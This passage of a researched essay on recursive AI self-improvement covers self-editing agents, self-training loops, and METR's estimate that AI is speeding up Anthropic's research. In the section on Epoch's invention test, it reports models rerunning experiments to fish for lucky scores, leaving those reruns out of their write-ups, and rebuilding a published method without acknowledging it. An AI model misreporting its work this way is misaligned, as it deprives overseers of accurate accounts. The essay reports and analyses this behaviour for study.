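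In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues avoided the formatting problem by giving a transferred editor a working grader that people had designed. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%, so the system could improve more than formatting. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions but worse at recognising fully correct ones. The experiment didn't compare the transferred editor with an untrained one, so we can't tell how much the transferred habits contributed.

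Zhang and colleagues also ran the mathematics task for 200 rounds with editors that could keep changing themselves. Hyperagents that started with the transferred code reached 0.640 and those that started fresh reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. Given enough time, the fresh agents evidently overcame the formatting problem and developed most of what they needed.

This looks like faster early improvement rather than a higher final score. The frozen editors gained 0.630 in 50 rounds, and another 150 rounds with the freedom to change the editor added only about 0.01. The figures come from separate runs, so a precise ratio of successive gains (q) would be meaningless, but q must be far below 1 even if we subtract 0.25 from the first gain to allow for formatting.

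The editors may have had little to do with the low ceiling. The grader designed by people scored 0.67 on the same test, and the best agent built from it scored 0.70, so there may have been little room to improve on 0.64. The model's weights, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed. Changes to the code can help a model use the mathematical knowledge it has, but can't give it more. Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds in all their settings, and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason.

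The researchers also loosened another constraint by letting the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In every run, the agents soon arrived at versions of a well-known method that gives a bonus to options that have been tried only a few times. The average test score on papers and robots was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rewritten rules and 0.532 with the rule the researchers had designed. None of these differences was significant, so making more of the system editable did not clearly help.

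A faster start could still compound if each new task took fewer rounds than the last and the system used the rounds it saved to improve its editor further. To test this, researchers would have to pass an editor through a long series of unrelated tasks and see whether it kept getting faster. Zhang and colleagues transferred their editors only once. They also counted rounds rather than computing power, and an evolved agent may call the model more often in each round, so part of any speed-up could come from extra computation.

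Most of the benefit of the school programmes also seemed to come early, probably because someone who already checks her work gains little from being told to check it.

### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also improve itself better. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) questioned this assumption even for coding, because they found a mismatch between agents' test scores and their potential for self-improvement. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* explains that an agent that does well now may have weak descendants, while a weaker one may start a more productive lineage.

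The system in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* rates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of the test tasks and its three descendants solve 48%, 50% and 52%. Agent B solves only 40%, but its descendants solve 50%, 60% and 70%. A system that compared only the agents' own scores would build on A, while one that compared their descendants' scores would build on B. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* also proves that, under certain assumptions, a system given the true value of this clade measure could act as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from the few descendants that exist so far.

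Zhang and colleagues used a related measure to choose which hyperagents to transfer. If agent *i* has a score α*ᵢ* and a set *D* of descendants, its growth score is

*G*(*i*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ (α*ⱼ* − α*ᵢ*) × 0.6^*d*

where the sum runs over the descendants *j*, and *d* is the number of generations between *i* and *j*. The factor of 0.6 gives an agent less credit for gains that came many edits later. If B's descendants are two children at 50% and 60% and a grandchild at 70%, its growth score is (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.36)/3, or about 0.10. With its descendants in the same arrangement, A's is zero to two decimal places.

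This measure can overrate an agent that scored 40% through bad luck, because its children will probably score higher even if its editor is no better than other agents'. Requiring at least three descendants, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces the noise in the children's scores but not in the parent's. Using the descendants' scores without subtracting the parent's avoids this problem.

Most self-improving systems choose which changes to keep by their immediate scores. These scores can be a poor guide to how well an agent's descendants will perform, just as students can overrate rereading when they judge it the same evening. Judging agents by their descendants is safer but slower. Someone must first build and test those descendants, so checking whether an agent has become better at improving takes more work than checking whether it gives better answers.

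### Later experiments

Several groups built on hyperagents in 2026. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) reran them with newer models and added a program that forecasts how a proposed edit will affect each task. If the forecast is worse than the parent's score, the editor can revise its draft once before the test. Every five rounds, the editor also proposes changes to the forecasting program, which the system adopts only if they make the next five forecasts more accurate.

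On 166 coding tasks that the agents had not trained on, the starting agent solved about 16%. Ordinary hyperagents raised this by 5.4 percentage points, and hyperagents with forecasts raised it by 13.3. A complete coding run used about 170 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with forecasts and 49 million without them. With forecasts, the average of the best score so far was 46% higher over 40 rounds, but only 11% higher when both systems used the same number of tokens.

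Much of the improvement may have come from revision itself. New agents solved an average of 17% of the ten preliminary tasks with ordinary hyperagents, and 29% with a fixed instruction for the editor to reconsider every draft. Using forecasts selectively also gave about 29%, while forecasting for every draft gave 36.5%. Letting the forecasting program change seemed to help a little compared with keeping it fixed, but the uncertainty range included no benefit and some harm.

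The forecasting program learned some sensible habits. In one run, it began looking up how often earlier agents had solved each task and using that rate as its starting estimate, as the Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to do. Its error, measured by a version of the Brier score, fell by about 3.5% on later edits.

Xie and colleagues then moved a forecasting program from papers and robots to mathematical grading. On held-out tasks, agents that started with it scored 4 percentage points higher than those with a fresh forecasting program and 8 points higher than ordinary hyperagents. This supports the idea that meta-level knowledge can transfer, and the formatting problem is less likely to affect this comparison because all the groups went through the same 40 rounds of evolution. But all five runs used the same transferred program, which the researchers had chosen partly because it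 contained few rules specific to its old tasks. The 4-point difference is also small for a test of only 100 tasks.

*MetaShare* (2026) describes a system with three editors that share what they learn. The system matched or exceeded the final scores of hyperagents in far fewer rounds. But it cost more than hyperagents in two of the three areas where its designers compared costs, and for some tasks they used published scores for hyperagents instead of running hyperagents again. So it isn't clear that the system improved more per unit of effort.

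Another difficulty is knowing what to edit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) models an agent as a set of parts and assumes that it solves a task only if every part the task needs is correct. A failure shows that at least one of those parts is wrong, but not which. If a task needs ten parts and one is faulty, an editor choosing at random has a 10% chance of picking the right one. Suppose a similar agent solves the task and differs in only two of those parts. The fault must be in one of the two, so the chance rises to 50%. An archive of agents therefore helps with diagnosis as well as providing new starting points. People rarely have anything like it, because a student can't compare herself with a copy that differs in two habits.

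The quality of the underlying model may matter more than any of these refinements. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a security study of self-modifying agents, tried to run hyperagents with three open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three produced only empty or broken edits, so the study had to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. This suggests that an editable improvement procedure is of little use until the model can make working edits, and none of these systems can change the model's weights. The study also found that both hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine accidentally exposed an answer key, which it removed before its own experiments. Such a leak could inflate scores, so the exact figures for both systems should be treated with some caution.

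## Models that learn from their own judgements

Developers can change a model's weights, rather than its scaffold, by training it on its own output. The model writes several answers to each question, something scores them, and the model trains on the best ones. The new model then repeats the process.

The scores may come from an outside source, such as a program that runs the model's code, or from the model itself. A model that scores its own answers needs no answer key, so the loop could run on any subject for as long as someone pays for the computers. But this loop uses only information already in the model.

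### Choosing among one's own answers

A model can still learn something this way, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to maths problems and 40 are right. When it checks them, it accepts 90% of the right answers (36) and 30% of the wrong ones (18). Two-thirds of the accepted answers are right, so training on them should raise its accuracy from 40% to about 67%.

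Choosing between answers adds nothing if the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose the model thinks that a price which rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up where it started. It will say that a £100 coat still costs £100, and when it checks its answers it will accept £100 and reject the correct answer, £96. If it accepts wrong answers as often as right ones overall, 40% of the answers it keeps will be right, the same as before. If it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, training on the answers it keeps will make it worse.

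Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the benefit of choosing the generation-verification gap. For a generator *f* and a judge *g*,

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*]) − *J*(*f*)

where *J* is the average score and *f*[*w*] is the generator's output after weighting each answer by the judge's verdict. In the simplest case the weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The gap in the first example is 0.67 − 0.40, or 0.27. It is roughly what one round of training can add, less whatever the model fails to absorb.

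Song and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on school maths problems over several rounds. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the largest model, with about ten times as many weights as the smallest, levelled off just as quickly. The example suggests why this happens. The 18 wrong answers remained because the model judged them correct. If it judges them the same way next time, it will accept all 54 answers again and gain nothing. It would gain from a second round only if its errors were partly random. If it accepted a new random 30% of wrong answers each time, accuracy would rise again, to 86%.

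After several rounds of training, the models solved more problems than before when they had one or a few attempts at each, but fewer when they had many. This is probably because the judge had rejected rare correct answers, and training had made them rarer.

Some tasks offer no gap to begin with. A completed 4 × 4 sudoku is easy to check, but only the largest models tested, with 70 billion weights or more, gained much from checking their own. Choosing among its own answers raised one of these models' accuracy from 9% to 26%. On trivia questions the gap was under one percentage point at every size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

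*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies the result on trivia. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, and the ability to confirm also lasted longer when training moved on to unrelated facts. Self-checking could therefore help while a model can confirm a fact but not produce it. But these models mostly judged answers that the researchers supplied, and a model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so they could not have filtered out their own outdated answers.

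As a model's answers improve, its remaining errors also become harder to spot. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator. For the gains to compound, each round would have to improve the model's judging at least as much as its answers.

### Self-rewarding models and model collapse

STaR (2022), one of the first loops to train a model on its own output, used the model's explanations whenever they led to the answer in an answer key. Self-rewarding language models (2024) also judged their own answers, and both the answers and the judging improved over successive rounds. That meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, calls it the first widely noted training loop to be genuinely recursive. The survey leaves open whether training the judge escapes the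 circularity of a model learning from its own judgements or only moves it elsewhere.

Other research suggested that training models on their own judgements would fail. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse", in which each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output and rare information is gradually lost. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 pages a model writes. If the next model trains on 1,000 of those pages, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case neither that model nor its successors can learn it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports that larger models collapse too, and that even a small share of synthetic text can cause collapse.

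Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoid collapse when developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. In the example, the fact can't disappear while the page it came from is still in the training set. The two findings may be compatible, since a small share of synthetic text could stop more data from improving a model even if it doesn't make each generation worse than the last. Song and colleagues describe a reliable verifier for synthetic data as one of the best defences against collapse, but a verifier can only remove bad answers, so it can't restore good ones that the model has stopped writing.

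### Self-play with a program as judge

In programming, a computer can check a model's answers by running code, and this check doesn't share the model's mistakes. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model invents programming puzzles and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out one of the three from the other two. It earns one reward for each correct solution and another for inventing a good puzzle. The second reward is the share of its attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail or all succeed, so a puzzle it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875.

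The model trained on no human-written problems, yet two versions with 7 billion weights improved by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points at mathematics, which they had not practised. Coding models trained in the usual way, on problems people had chosen, gained only 0.65 points at mathematics. The two versions' training transferred much more broadly than self-play did in Go. However, their earlier training had already included a great deal of mathematical text, so practice at programming may have helped them use what they had learned from it.

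One way to find out is to give the original model and the trained one the same number of attempts at each problem. If the trained model is ahead after one attempt but not after hundreds, training has mostly made it more reliable at reaching solutions the original could already find. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that Absolute Zero models did better than the original models with few attempts and worse with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

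Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can never reach a solution that the original model had no chance of producing. This is true, but it doesn't rule out a solution that the original model would find once in a billion attempts, and a loop that made such a solution common would be very useful.

The evidence so far suggests that self-training loops rarely compound their gains. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a model that trained itself for three rounds on string-transformation puzzles whose answers a program could check. Its gains neither sped up nor collapsed, and depended on how much room for improvement was left. In all four independent runs, the original model overtook the trained one with enough attempts.

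Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, examined 22 individual competition maths problems that a Qwen model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three rounds of self-training improved the model's results on at most two of them, even when the researchers used an answer key to select the training examples. Three rounds of training on a stronger model's solutions improved the Qwen model's results on 8 to 11. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems that the Qwen model had never solved.

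A model can use an answer key to learn which of its attempts worked, but a teacher also shows it attempts that it would hardly ever make. Self-training seems to leave a model in a similar position to the woman who got stuck at 18 digits, who had the same feedback as SF but lacked a method. Developers of the most capable models cannot solve this by using a teacher, because no stronger model exists for theirs to learn from.

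### Loops that get worse

Some loops do not just level off. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a method called R-Zero for 15 rounds. One part of the system writes maths questions and another answers each of them several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. They tested the system on 500 problems it had not trained on:

| Round | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of eight | Different correct methods per problem |
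|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, so part of the decline could be due to how the model formatted its answers. But the variety of all its solutions, correct or not, also fell by more than a third, which formatting would not explain. Scores for five other methods rose, levelled off and declined in the same way.

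A majority vote rewards the model for agreeing with itself, whether or not it is right. Another cause may be that the model stops learning anything new from the questions. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that self-play questions can look varied while testing the same few skills, and that a system may avoid repeating questions within a batch but still repeat them in later batches.

Wang and colleagues measured novelty by training a small model on one round's questions and answers, then testing how much worse it predicted the next round's. In the main run, this difference reached zero one round before accuracy peaked. Stopping once the difference stayed low raised the six methods' average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the result of stopping at the best time. In a separate test of their own method, carefully chosen outside data added another 2.1 points after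 self-training had stopped improving accuracy. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) likewise argues that these systems need to seek out new information.

A good verifier does not prevent decline either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a Qwen model on competitive programming, with a grader that marked each program right or wrong. In one run, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The share also repeatedly rose and fell in shorter runs. Lin thinks the model came to rely on a few brittle patterns that had earned rewards early, and lost its broader ability to write code. The tasks and the grader stayed the same throughout, so the fault was in the training procedure.

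A system may not be learning what its developers intended, even when its scores keep rising. *VISIONSI* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions about images and improve by rewriting their own instructions while their weights stay fixed. Self-improvement raised accuracy by 7.3 points on average, but 3.8 of those points remained when the researchers blurred the images. In one case, the revised instructions gave "metal" as a sample answer to questions about materials. When asked what a bus was made of, the agent answered "metal" and cited a bicycle as evidence. The scoring checked only the answer, so correct guesses scored as well as answers based on the image.

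### Models that write their own study notes

A student may learn a chapter better by writing notes than by rereading it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system that trains a model to write notes for itself. The model reads a passage and writes notes listing its implications. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the notes, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The original model then trains on whichever notes led to the best answers, so it gradually learns to write notes that are easier to learn from.

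The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly after studying one passage, or 200 passages together:

| Study material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passages only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages and notes by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

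SEAL practised on single passages, so its advantage with 200 passages suggests it learned something general about writing notes. It also learned to choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. After practice, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. But this test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

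This is meta-level learning, and it levelled off quickly too. SEAL overtook GPT-4.1's notes after two rounds, and each further round added less. The feedback also came from outside the model, because SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage it trains on. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself, but that would bring back the problem of a judge that shares the learner's mistakes.

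SEAL's biggest weakness is forgetting. As the model learned from one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. Each round of training adjusts weights that also store older material, and SEAL's training did not reward the model for keeping it.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a newer model also decide what kind of notes to write. Its accuracy peaked at 45.1%, while the best human-written instruction, which was simply to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, reached 50.3%. The model's ideas soon became very similar. Showing it a record of its best and worst earlier ideas helped at first but could also make this happen sooner. As with hyperagents, giving the system control of more of the process did not beat a good human design.

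### What models know about their own errors

All of these loops would work better if models could detect their own errors. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common rating was 10. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. This skill partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions there were poorly calibrated.

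Research from 2025 suggests that models often have information about their errors but don't use it. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could often predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct, though less well when the topic changed. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on questions that had no answer or lacked necessary information. Models trained to reason step by step were often worse at declining to answer than models without that training, and some gave a confident answer even after their reasoning included doubts. These models had some of what Nelson and Narens call monitoring, but little of what they call control.

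In the same year, Kargupta and colleagues compared the written reasoning of 18 models with that of people thinking aloud about the same problems. People spent more time than the models considering how to approach a problem. As problems became less well defined, the models used a narrower range of strategies, though these problems required a wider range, and they often rechecked things they had already confirmed. The models could reason in better ways but did not do so unprompted.

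Developers can plausibly close this gap. The signals and the habits already exist, so training may only have to connect them to what the model does. Text on the internet shows people's conclusions much more often than how they managed their thinking, so models may never have had much practice at managing theirs. Developers also have a commercial reason to do so, because a model that stops checking at the right time costs less to run. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a modest amount of training in criticising solutions, combined with several rounds of revision, led to large gains on hard maths problems. A model that caught more of its own errors would produce cleaner training data for its successor and more reliable research.

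The evidence against this is that the improvements don't yet transfer well. Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use the kind of thinking that had worked best on each type of problem, and this hurt performance almost as often as it helped. The harm was greatest in weaker models, and the researchers did not try the method on the strongest model in their study, so it may work better on newer ones. Liu's models learned to criticise maths solutions and improved at maths, which is near transfer (to a closely related task). Confidence training had similar limits in people.

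Better judgement might also raise the plateau without removing it. If the model in the first example accepted only 10% of its wrong answers instead of 30%, it would keep 36 right and 6 wrong, and its accuracy would rise to 86% instead of 67%. But if it still accepted those 6 wrong answers in the second round, that round would add nothing, as before. The ratio of successive gains (q) rises only if each round also teaches the model to recognise errors it used to miss.

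### Testing and restoring a model

Outside checks are as important for models as for people, but a developer can test a model on thousands of scored questions before and after every change, while a student might take a few exams a year. If a change makes the model worse, the developer can go back to an earlier version.

Lin put one group of models through ten short training runs in a row, each starting from where the last had ended. A second group started each run from the best version in the previous one and also stopped sooner. At the end, the first group solved 11.8% of the programming tasks and the second solved 22.2%. The second figure is an average of only three trials, and some of the benefit may have come from stopping sooner. A better training method reached 20.7% without returning to earlier versions. Combining the two approaches gave 17.0%, because one of the three trials collapsed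 in its last run.

Going back depends on noticing the damage, which takes more testing than one might expect. Xu and colleagues tested a model twice on the same 200 problems, with one attempt at each and no training in between. The model seemed to have lost the ability to solve 9 problems and gained it for 6. With 128 attempts at each problem, the false losses fell to 1 and the false gains to 0. Real losses then became visible among 1,163 problems that the original model solved only some of the time. Training made 88 to 106 of these unreliable, compared with 8 for an untrained model. The losses occurred both with self-training and with a stronger teacher.

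Restoring an earlier model also discards everything learned since. If SEAL has forgotten the first passage by the time it studies the twentieth, restoring an earlier version recovers the first but loses the twentieth. A developer who wants both has to train on old and new material together, or reject harmful changes. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a training loop that takes the second approach. It keeps a change only if a target score improves and other abilities stay within a small tolerance of where they were, and it records failed changes to avoid repeating them. Losses within the tolerance could still add up over many rounds, and the rule protects only tested abilities.

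## AI systems doing AI research

Companies that build AI mostly improve their models by finding better training methods and then training a successor. If AI systems could do that research, each generation could help design a better one, as I. J. Good imagined in 1965. So far, AI systems have done badly when researchers gave them a whole research project. Yet Anthropic, whose staff rely heavily on its models, seems to be improving them about twice as fast as before.

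### Tests of invention

Agents already do well at research tasks that a computer can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents beat human experts at tuning the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after a researcher gave it a loosely worded prompt. Sol had to find suitable settings, choose the chips, start the training and check that it was running properly. This is useful engineering, but it relied on existing methods, and Luna is not Sol's successor.

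In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could invent a method. The researchers chose a recent technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to develop a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip (GPU), worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

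On a generous reading, Sol's best method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar running times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method was of no real use, achieving 2% of SDPO's improvement according to Epoch's full report.

Both models wrote up their work as a success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely. If luck typically moves a score up or down by one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs will on average look about 1.5 points better than the method is. The models' written reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left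 them out. A person who delegates research to such a model has to check every result, which uses up some of the time saved.

Owen and Bye also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several experiments failed. Neither matched the original result, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

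SDPO is a demanding standard for comparison because it is a published success, and people rarely publish their failures. Many human researchers given the same problem and 3,000 hours might have done no better than Sol. The test also covers only one invention. It is good evidence that these models could not reliably match strong human research, but weaker evidence of how they compare with a typical researcher.

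Epoch's task came with a score to improve, but Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research where part of the difficulty is deciding what would count as an answer. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for GPUs and full access to the web. Those researchers, who had worked on the same questions for months, then graded the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

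The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then ruled them out using small or artificial datasets. In both runs it abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and did not fundamentally change its approach afterwards. It also finished with hours to spare and less than half of the $3,000 spent, although its instructions encouraged it to use the rest.

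A failure to notice problems doesn't fully explain these results. The agent had to send its drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. Its own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agent usually responded by adding caveats to its findings instead of redesigning the experiments, so in Nelson and Narens's terms it had monitoring but poor control.

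Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Anonymous reviewers would have avoided that bias, but they judge papers inconsistently and usually know less about the exact question.

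### Anthropic's faster progress

An AI system may greatly speed up research without being able to do a whole project. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff looked for this effect by spending eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use, and by interviewing about fifteen employees.

Anthropic measures its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the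 true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, though it thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

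Outsiders can't check either of these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One METR team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

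Anthropic's own figures were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public report from August in which Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of 2. In a confidential version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

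The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning threshold. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

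METR's findings are compatible with AI's failures in the tests of invention. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers saw early signs that this might change. An agent that chooses poor research questions can still save much time for a person who chooses good ones. Anthropic's staff also had unreleased models, which were probably better than those in either test.

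### Doubts about the index

A company's index can rise faster than its models' usefulness. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's earlier model Mythos Preview, warns that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would make its scores look better than independent tests would find. The analysis mentions that the writer Ramez Naam tried to address this by using a Claude model to put Mythos Preview's score on the public scale. It also suggests that Mythos Preview's large jump in ability may have come partly from unusually heavy use of computing power, in which case later models could return to a slower pace.

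Mowshowitz replies that a single jump no longer fits the data. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models that came after it make that argument hard to defend, and adding the latest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Tuning to benchmarks also can't explain the acceleration unless the tuning has increased. If Anthropic had always inflated its scores by five points, they would still have risen at the same rate. But nobody outside the company can test its unreleased models, so the best evidence against a temporary jump relies on the measurements that Naam was trying to correct.

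High scores don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Progress may still have sped up, since older models might have done far worse. But we can't assume that models are getting better at research twice as fast just because they gain twice as many points a year.

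### The labour behind a doubling

Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as fast if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, it would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have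 caused all of the acceleration.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important:

algorithmic progress = constant × labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute keeps growing only at its old rate, doubling algorithmic progress takes 2², or 4, times the labour, and tripling it takes 3², or 9. The table shows how much the answer depends on how fast overall progress really is:

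| Share of earlier progress from algorithms | Labour needed if overall progress is 2 times as fast | Labour needed if it is 1.4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 9 times | 3.2 times |
| Two-thirds | 6.3 times | 2.6 times |
| All | 4 times | 2 times |

The right-hand column uses METR's estimate that includes all developers' models. Both columns assume that each point on the index represents the same proportional gain in capability.

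Cotra then allows for diminishing returns, because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. Suppose every doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next one take 1.5 times as much research effort, where effort combines labour and experiments. If efficiency used to double every year and now doubles twice a year, after a year the algorithms are one doubling ahead of the old path, and the next improvement is 1.5 times as hard to find. To keep up the new pace, the company needs 2 × 1.5, or 3, times the effort it would have needed on the old path. If experiment compute hasn't sped up, that takes 9 times the labour, compared with 4 times at the beginning.

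Cotra estimates that AI now multiplies Anthropic's research labour by about 10, with wide uncertainty. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Hiring nine more people for every researcher would help much less, because they would have to divide up the work and keep one another informed. AI agents working in parallel also have to do this to some extent, so running ten times as many won't by itself multiply useful labour by ten.

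Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's figure. This agreement is weak evidence, since developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, partly for this reason. Anthropic's code output is easier to count. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR research note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) argues that the coding figure alone implies a more than twofold speed-up for individual researchers.

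Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the most straightforward reading to be that the company would do equally well without any AI if its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including their thinking and meetings. The post called a gain that large very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

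### More labour or more experiments

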